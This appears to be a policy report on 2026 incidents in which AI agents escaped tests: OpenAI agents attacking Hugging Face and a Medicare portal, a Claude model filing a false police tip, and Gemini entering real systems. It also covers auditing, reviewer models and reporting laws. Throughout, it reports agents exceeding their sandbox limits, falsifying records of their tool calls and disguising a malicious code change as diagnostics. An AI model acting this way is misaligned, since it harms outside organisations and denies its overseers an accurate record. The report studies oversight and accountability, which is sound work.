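The disagreement over records is harder to explain. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the record did not match what the agent had run. All were small, obvious tests, although METR says it might have missed subtler ones. METR's finding and OpenAI's statement could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. ExploitGym's grader, for example, did not read transcripts. But METR, which did not see OpenAI's report before publication, guessed that any grader that did read them would use the kind of transcript METR had. OpenAI could clear this up by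 naming the log it meant. If an unaltered log exists, an investigator could compare it with the 96 transcripts to find out what the agents ran.

Both companies also revised what they had published. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that one edit replaced a strong statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. He also notes that OpenAI later added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are a failure only if the organisation makes them silently, which seems right.

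### What outsiders had to take on trust

METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for several things. OpenAI replaced the overloaded server on 6 July, and the new one started without the old messages. METR saw one transcript from before that date and accepted OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. OpenAI says in its report that it preserved the old server's storage, so an investigator with wider access could presumably read the earlier messages.

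METR also could not be certain that its copy of the message board was accurate. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the server to feasibly edit or delete messages. METR thinks they probably did neither. A tamper-evident log with a root hash stored outside OpenAI could have helped to show whether they had. METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01.30 on 12 July.

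OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. This is reassuring, but readers have to trust METR's statement.

METR's investigation did not cover some of the claims that most help OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also says that the safeguards in its products can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in this test. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself. In its summary of the report, OpenAI says that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding. The full report describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained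 to assist OpenAI's lawyers, and does not list which findings CrowdStrike checked.

Readers know far less about a similar case at Google. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, found no public technical report on a test in May in which Google's Gemini model accessed the systems of three real organisations. Google says the model stopped each time. Raftari sorts evidence into three levels and puts traceable statements from the parties to an incident in the highest. That is a good way to avoid rumours, but a traceable statement from an interested company may still be wrong, and nobody outside Google can check Google's statement against a published log.

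### Comparing the report with somebody else's log

Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, which OpenAI could not edit. Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline and gets 17,613 actions. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. This linked two investigations that had started separately.

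A second log is also useful where it disagrees with the first. Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04.01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events lists its first confirmed access of this kind at 11.34 that day, seven and a half hours later. The two companies may be describing different machines, or using different standards for "confirmed". If they mean the same machine, OpenAI's account starts too late, and somebody should investigate what happened in the hours it leaves out.

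This remedy leaves much of the work to the victim. Hugging Face had to keep detailed logs and reconstruct thousands of events, with help from outside forensic specialists. A small supplier could not do that, though comparing a bank statement with a payment log takes little effort.

Hugging Face's record had the same limits as a bank's. Hugging Face could not identify the model from it, and it contained nothing about the message board inside OpenAI. Hugging Face also had flaws in its own software to explain, so it too had a stake in the account it gave.

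### Asking a different model

A company can have an AI model check the agent's report against the log, but the choice of model matters. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse transcripts from agents that ran on the same model or on another OpenAI model of comparable scale. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

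The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that the label was deceptive. METR asked a second to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR saw no specific sign that its analysis agents lied, but is not confident it would have noticed.

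A model from another developer might be less likely to excuse the behaviour. Suppose each of two reviewing models misses 20% of false claims. Both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones. In that case the second review catches nothing new and creates a false sense of safety. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so the true figure is probably in between. METR relied on OpenAI's models, so its investigation can't show how much adding a model from another developer would have helped.

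Besides the $400,000 of computing, this would require OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts, perhaps by running the model on OpenAI's own computers. The competitor would also have to cooperate, because safety filters can block analysis of hacking. METR had this problem until OpenAI gave it a model without the filters.

A reviewing model can also overclaim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, more than half of every model's incomplete runs were misleading, so a reviewer's claim to have read all 1,300 transcripts needs checking too. The harness can at least count how many transcripts the reviewer opened.

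### Human spot checks

People can read a sample of the transcripts. Most of METR's were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). At roughly 750,000 words per million tokens and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a transcript of two million tokens would take one person 100 hours to read, and 1,300 of that length would take about 65 working years.

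A sample works well for common problems. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified tool calls, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include several. But if something serious happened in only one of the 1,300 transcripts, a sample that size has a one in thirteen chance of including it.

The reader also has to recognise the problem. METR's staff found short extracts hard to interpret without a lot of context, and their analysis agents had chosen many of the extracts the staff read. A person who checks only what an AI reviewer has flagged may catch false alarms but will not find problems the reviewer missed, so some of the sample should be random. The person also needs enough time to follow each case from beginning to end, which means checking fewer cases.

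### Auditors with guaranteed access

METR got most of what it needed because OpenAI chose to provide it. On 3 August, METR proposed a wider set of data that would let it check for missing activity. OpenAI preferred to keep using the existing set because assembling the rest would take a long time. OpenAI changed its mind the following week, after its own check confirmed how much was missing. The wider set revealed the falsified tool calls. A less willing company could have stopped after the first visit and still announced that outsiders had investigated.

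METR's staff knew that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They write that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor whose access is guaranteed by contract or law would not have to worry about future invitations. The guarantee should also cover publication, with redactions limited to matters such as unrepaired security flaws and personal data.

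Such an audit would be slow and expensive. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to examine root causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and to assess whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The auditors would need rare skills, and the company would have to trust them with material that a thief or competitor would want.

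A right of access also can't recover records that no longer exist. METR estimates that it lost 3–4% of the agents' activity when the machines they ran on reset themselves. An auditor may not know that something is missing. One who received only the transcripts from Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents might well have confirmed that there were three and missed the fourth. As Raftari puts it, an audit is only as credible as its coverage. The auditor should therefore also get a count of all test runs from a separate source, such as the records of computer time. If those records show 1,400 runs and the company hands over 1,300 transcripts, the auditor can ask for the other 100.

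## Who is told, and how soon

METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack four weeks after its first visit to OpenAI, and many people who need a report can't wait that long. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster on Thursday night, the company has to tell the bank on Friday morning, while an engineer who wants to retrain the model can wait for a more careful account. A company therefore has to decide who receives a report, how much of it each recipient sees and who is told first.

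### From the user to the public

The user is the person who gave the agent its task, such as an accounts clerk who started an overnight run. She knows what she meant by her instructions, so she can often tell quickly whether a strange result is a mistake. She should see what the agent did for her, but not other people's runs or the passwords the agent used.

The deployer's responsible manager can withdraw the agent's access to the payment system, stop similar agents and pay for repairs. She shouldn't receive the full log every morning, because the payment that matters would be hard to find in it. She also shouldn't be the only recipient. In the invoice case, she had switched off the check on changed bank details herself, so a report that mentions the setting should go to a director too.

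An affected party can check and secure its own systems. The supplier can confirm that £48,000 never arrived, and a company whose server an agent entered can fix the vulnerability, search its logs and change its passwords. Each affected party should receive everything that concerns its own systems and nothing about other victims. US officials said on 9 October 2026 that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

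Only the developer can retrain the model, and it may be able to see whether the model has done the same thing for other customers. The developer needs the trajectory, but the invoice company should first remove the suppliers' names and bank details.

A regulator can insist on answers. For example, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A regulator can also compare reports from companies that would not show them to each other. It should not receive working passwords or customer records it doesn't need, because an archive of every company's weaknesses would attract thieves.

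Other companies that are told about a fault can check whether they have it too. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real systems during tests run by Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can hack. Irregular says the breaches were all part of one issue and that it told the developers in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the four companies then made separate announcements over seven weeks, so the breaches looked unrelated to the public. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left its test systems connected to the internet. A single notice about that mistake would have been more useful to others running similar tests, and it could have left out the victims' names and any details of unreleased models.

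Members of the public can switch to other companies and press legislators to act. Twelve days after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach described below, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent. The public should not receive personal data or instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw.

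A company should first notify whoever can still limit the damage, rather than follow this order of nearness. In the invoice case, that is the bank, even though it had no part in choosing or running the agent.

### Four delays in three cases

Four delays separate an agent's action from the moment the public hears of it:

- from the agent's action until the company detects it
- from detection until someone with the authority to respond hears about it
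- from then until the affected party receives notice
- from that notice until the public hears

A single figure for lateness can hide which stage of reporting caused the delay. The "84 days" often quoted for the Medicare breach run from the breach to OpenAI's notice and leave out the two weeks before the public heard. Better monitoring shortens the time to detection, but it doesn't prevent a month's delay while a lawyer holds a draft email. Three cases from 2026 show how much the length of each stage can vary.

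In June, an experimental OpenAI model had the task of finding how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. It couldn't get the figures, so it exploited a flaw in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance, and read internal files.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming to recall someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

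In May, Google's Gemini was taking one of Irregular's tests, which involved fictional companies, at least one of which shared its name with a real business. Gemini guessed the password to one real system and used login details from a public repository to enter two more.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Three companies (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 June | 18 July | May |
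| Developer detects it | By 12 August | 28 September | Late July |
| Someone with authority hears | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Affected party receives notice | 10 September | 7 October | Not public |
| Public hears | 24 September | 9 October | 18 September |
| **Action to detection** | Up to 54 days | 72 days | About 7 to 13 weeks |
| **Detection to notice** (two delays together) | At least 29 days | 9 days | Not public |
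| **Notice to publication** | 14 days | 2 days | Not public |
| Company's statement | Found the activity in mid-August; should have shared preliminary findings sooner | Discovered the tip on 28 September and stopped the test | Learned of the breaches in July; made the three companies aware; no harm |
| Affected party's statement | Waited "way too long" for notice | Delay was "unacceptable" | None, as Google has not named the companies |

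The Medicare dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Most come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The statement also relays Anthropic's date of discovery.

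News reports disagree on several of these figures, mostly for innocent reasons. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the Medicare breach to 18 June, while the released documents put it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Both are right, because the documents use Australian time and it was still 18 June in San Francisco. The widely reported delay of 84 days is counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, and using one time zone for both dates gives 83 days.

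The date of discovery is less certain. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the date as mid-August, but TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives both mid-August and July. The July date probably comes from confusion with the Hugging Face incident, which prompted the review that found the breach. But the documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so someone may have noticed it earlier.

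The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip, but Anthropic took 81 days. Fischer and Presta put the delay in the Gemini case at nearly two months, counting from when Google learned of the breaches, while TechRadar counts from when the breaches happened and puts it at roughly four.

Google's account is the hardest to check. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president: "we ensured the three entities were made aware". Readers can't tell from this when the companies were told, or whether Google or Irregular told them.

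None of the developers has published the date when someone with authority learned of the problem. The delay between someone first noticing a problem and a senior person learning of it can matter a good deal, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed. A report form could ask for both dates and the senior person's name.

### An email to a public inbox

The best public record of an internal delay comes from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems. OpenAI emailed it at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public that was checked once a day. Staff found the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

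After the weekend, the agency began to check whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday 15 September it confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m., more than five days after the email arrived. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard on 19 September, as did the country's AI Safety Institute.

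The wording of the email probably contributed to this. It began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" that OpenAI had identified in a review of model activity, and recommended that the responsible team investigate. Only then did it describe what the model had done. Staff who skimmed it could have mistaken a notice of an actual break-in for another bug report. Services Australia at first rated the incident as low-impact.

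OpenAI could have opened its notice with "Our AI model entered your server without permission on 19 June" and also telephoned. It has a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted on 16 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports Albanese's view that the manner of the notification was "unacceptable". A sensible rule would be that a company has not given notice until a person at the receiving organisation acknowledges it. The recipient has some responsibility too, and TechRadar's contributor advises organisations to make sure AI developers can find the right contact.

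Recipients can also delay publication. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach would be published unless both sides consented. Silence makes sense while a flaw is open, but the portal had already been offline for three days. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the police in Philadelphia issued a press release on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic published its report the same day. It seems best to let either side publish after a fixed period, with a short extension if the repair is unfinished.

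### Waiting for a finished investigation

OpenAI let a month pass between its discovery and its email because it aimed to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies informed as it learned more.

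There is a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI was searching records of billions of agent runs, which is bound to produce false alarms, and an agency that receives many baseless warnings may ignore later ones. Early figures are also often wrong. Anthropic's count of its hacking incidents, for example, rose from three to four.

But these are reasons to confirm a breach before reporting it, and confirming a breach takes much less time than explaining it. OpenAI's security team had a written account of the incident by 12 August. For the next 29 days, Services Australia, which could have fixed the flaw, didn't know about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

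Evidence can also disappear during a long investigation. TechRadar's contributor warns that organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. OpenAI's email arrived on day 83, so if Services Australia followed that practice, another eight days could have left it with no record of its own to compare with OpenAI's account.

The extra month didn't even make the notice reliable. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later, according to Anews, OpenAI's apology listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. The two statements may use "credentials" differently. In the meantime, a briefing for the minister had repeated that there was no such evidence. A notice marked "preliminary" might have prompted the agency to change its passwords anyway.

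Google also investigated before it told the owners of the three systems, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. It made no public announcement until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped each time. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Auch Google-KI Gemini ist aus Testsystemen ausgebrochen* adds that Google saw no need for an announcement because there was no damage, and that an expert the Journal consulted disagreed.

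Google's own experience counts against its position. RMF24 reports that Google learned about Gemini's breaches only because Irregular went back over its tests after the attack on Hugging Face became public. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review prompted by the same news. If Hugging Face had kept quiet because the attack was over, these breaches might still be undiscovered.

### A deadline that starts at discovery

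Lawmakers often start a reporting deadline when the company discovers the incident, which is understandable because a company can't report what it doesn't know. But Hoefer notes that the Philadelphia tip involves at least three different time periods, and a deadline of this kind limits only the time after discovery.

If every company had followed a rule to notify the affected party within 72 hours of discovery, the Philadelphia police would have heard on day 75 instead of day 81, and Services Australia by day 57 instead of day 83. Most of the delay would have remained in both cases.

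Starting the deadline at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for breaches. If two companies' agents each break into twelve outside systems a year, one company might review its logs every night, find all twelve breaches and report each within four days of its happening. The other might check its logs briefly in December, find one breach and report it the next day. Both would meet every deadline, but the careless company would appear to have the safer agent. A company that deleted its logs every week might never have to report anything.

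Companies can also argue about what counts as discovery. It could be when an alert fires, when an engineer becomes suspicious or when a lawyer agrees that the event qualifies. The law should set discovery at an early point, such as when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Google's reporting period would then have started no later than Irregular's message in late July.

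The easiest correction is to put the date of the action on every report and publish the delay between the action and the report. A developer that regularly takes ten weeks to notice its agents' behaviour would then have to explain the delay to customers. This would not help with incidents that the developer never finds.

A second deadline could run from the action itself, so that a company had to report within, say, 30 days of a breach whether or not it had noticed it. That would penalize poor detection, but it would also punish companies for searching old records. OpenAI would already have missed the deadline when it found the Medicare incident, and next time it might decide not to search. The penalty could be much lower for incidents that a company finds and reports itself than for those an outsider finds first. GovAI, a think tank whose work Hoefer describes, likewise recommends finding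 ways to encourage candid and early reports.

The most promising correction is probably a duty to look for problems. A developer might have to review every test run with live internet access within a week and record how many runs it reviewed. An inspector could check this without waiting for anything to go wrong. Having people read every run would be expensive, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an automated search that no human team could have done by hand. A weekly review would have cut the 72 days in Philadelphia to about seven, if the reviewers had recognised the form as a problem.

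### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders can trigger the reporting deadline for a company that isn't looking for incidents. Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

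The affected party often doesn't notice the incident, though. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, because their website had flagged it as spam. Services Australia had missed the breach of its portal, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why. Even a victim who notices something odd may not know that an AI agent was involved or whose it was. Developers could help by having their agents identify themselves to the websites they visit and give an address for complaints. An agent trying to get around a restriction might leave this information out, so the harness should add it.

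In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for reporting channels that don't depend on the developer. They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them. They think this is the wrong test for agents, whose risk depends more on how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they have. A small model with access to a hospital's records could be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions.

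Matias and Zhang's strongest point concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. When such a model misbehaves, its developer can't see the log and may never hear about it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents from these models and those that use them.

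They also worry that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They suggest infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, common standards for their contents, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Nobody yet knows how many useful reports an independent channel would attract. A hospital clerk would need a short form that doesn't ask which model was responsible, and legal protection if she was reporting her employer.

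The channel would have some of the problems that the Medicare and Philadelphia cases exposed. Services Australia had a public address for tips, and an important message sat there for a day and a half. The Philadelphia police had one too, and an AI model used it to send them false information. Any open channel for reports about agents will also receive reports written by agents, some of them invented. A filter strict enough to stop the invented reports will also stop some honest ones.

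The channel's operators could ask each reporter for something they can check, such as the time of the event and a few lines from a server's log, and then ask the developer to search its records for that time and the address in the log. The developer would often find a matching entry for an honest report but usually not for an invented one. For an open-weight model, there may be no developer's log to search, so the operators would have to ask the company that ran the agent, if they could find it.

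## What the law requires of AI developers

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and it probably broke no AI law by waiting. The EU, California and China already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the beginning of 2027. Most of the Western duties apply only after serious harm, such as a death or a billion dollars of damage, and agents that break into other people's systems have so far caused much less harm than that.

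### The duties side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
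| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | The same, for companies that signed the code | First report in 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | As for Article 55 | As for Article 55 | None of its own | 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | As for Article 55 | Up to €15 million or more | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
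| California, SB 53: incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53: internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
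| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially California's definition of an incident | 72 hours | An agency of the state | Some limits on sharing what companies submit | In New York, up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Beginning of 2027 |

All of these reports go to government bodies, and none of the rules in the table requires a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's agent has entered it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before Services Australia received its email. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento, and it would have led to a warning for Australia only if someone there had thought to send one.

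### Models, systems and a postponement

Under the EU's AI Act, the reporting duty depends on whether an incident involves a general-purpose model or a high-risk system. A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many kinds of task and is built into other companies' products. Article 55 covers the most capable of these models, which carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A high-risk system is a finished product for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and Article 73 covers its provider.

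Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment agent on an OpenAI model, and the agent rejects every applicant over fifty. That would probably infringe a fundamental right, so under Article 73 the firm would have to tell the authorities in the country where it happened. If OpenAI itself sold the agent, it would report to the AI Office instead. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 75(1a) makes this exception for companies that provide both the model and the system. The invoice agent is probably on neither of the Act's lists, so nobody would have to report the £48,000 payment under Article 73.

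Article 73's reporting duty has technically applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the other requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then the reporting duty has little practical effect, so the software firm could probably leave its agent's actions unreported for another year without breaching the Act.

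The amendments did not postpone Article 55. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine developers for breaching them. The maximum fine in the table comes from KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

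The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause, and the company must keep its documents for at least five years.

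Signatories also have to look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. This is the closest current law comes to the duty to search recommended in the previous section. It's weaker because a company could follow every news story about its agents without ever reading their logs.

### State laws and China's rules

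California's SB 53 imposes the only reporting duty of this kind already in force in the United States. A report needs little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that officials won't learn from such a report how hard it was for a model to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

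SB 53 also requires routine reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is useful because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and it may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal use. If OpenAI assessed the risk afterwards, California should have received a summary, though the public has no right to see it.

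Arnold and Llerena identify a bad incentive in disclosure duties that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less. For example, a developer that spends only an afternoon testing whether its model could sabotage the company's servers can truthfully report no concerns, even if a month of testing might have produced alarming results.

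New York and Illinois shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. The shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the two states' definition, which they copied almost exactly from California's.

Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, as quoted in a 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty depends on what a model wrote, so it would not obviously apply if an agent secretly copied a hospital's files.

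China also has general rules on cybersecurity incidents. A 2023 draft would have required reports within an hour of serious incidents, such as those causing direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $694,000). The final version, in force since November 2025, keeps the one-hour limit for critical infrastructure and gives most other network operators four hours. Whoever runs the network must report, so if an agent broke into a Chinese power company, the company would have to report it, perhaps without knowing that an agent was responsible.

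### When an agent breaks in and nobody is hurt

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the Western definitions. Hundreds of agents broke into a real company, but nobody died, no power station failed and the known financial damage was limited.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
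- infringement of fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside all four. The Commission has stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the code's five-day deadline is based on the same reading. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the code is voluntary.

Even if the attack was serious enough, Article 55 may not have covered the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Act also exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico responds that the AI Office won't apply the rules inside a test, but that they apply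 once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face. The companies may well challenge that reading in court.

The Commission could also argue that Article 55 already applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, if that model was on the EU market in July. The Act also requires developers to assess risks from developing a model, as well as from selling it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A fine on that basis would hold OpenAI accountable for the break-in without settling whether the company had to report it.

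Arnold and Llerena find four kinds of critical safety incident in the laws of the three American states. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model is one of those three, so a developer that lost control for a month would have nothing to report under that category if nobody was hurt.

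The remaining kind requires no injury. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR has since found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it received, and an agent that disguised a malicious change as temporary diagnostics. This makes deception easier to argue, although METR describes the falsified calls as small and obvious tests. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the second condition is arguably met too. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to establish. A lawyer for California could argue that 700 agents joining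 an attack nobody ordered is about as clear a warning as anyone will get. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the damage was far below a billion dollars and that most improvements in AI increase what a model could do in theory.

| Rule | Did it require a report on the Hugging Face attack? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear | The listed harms did not obviously occur, and the main model was unreleased |
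| EU code of practice | Probably, as a commitment | It has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | The agents were not a high-risk system |
| SB 53 | Arguably not | A deceptive model must also demonstrate greater catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Not yet in force, and the definition is essentially California's |

No binding law clearly required a report. Fischer and Presta add that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. Those breakouts would include the Medicare breach and Google's three break-ins. The visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police seem even further from meeting the definition.

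Developers have had to decide for themselves what to report to the European Commission, and the results look uneven. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* cites outside researchers' count of 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit flaws in the site. OpenAI filed an incident report about this with the Commission. It filed none about another incident, known as RubyGems after a library of software packages. A Commission spokesman confirmed this to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules, but the article acknowledges that the law isn't clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

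Arnold and Llerena object to these definitions mainly because a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether they apply. Officials often hoped to learn from the report itself whether a model deceived anyone, or what an escape implies about future catastrophes. A trigger should depend on facts that an engineer can see on the first day, such as an agent having reached a computer outside the test.

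### The AI Office's questions

The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic began informally. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said both companies had told them about their hacking incidents before disclosing the incidents publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later.

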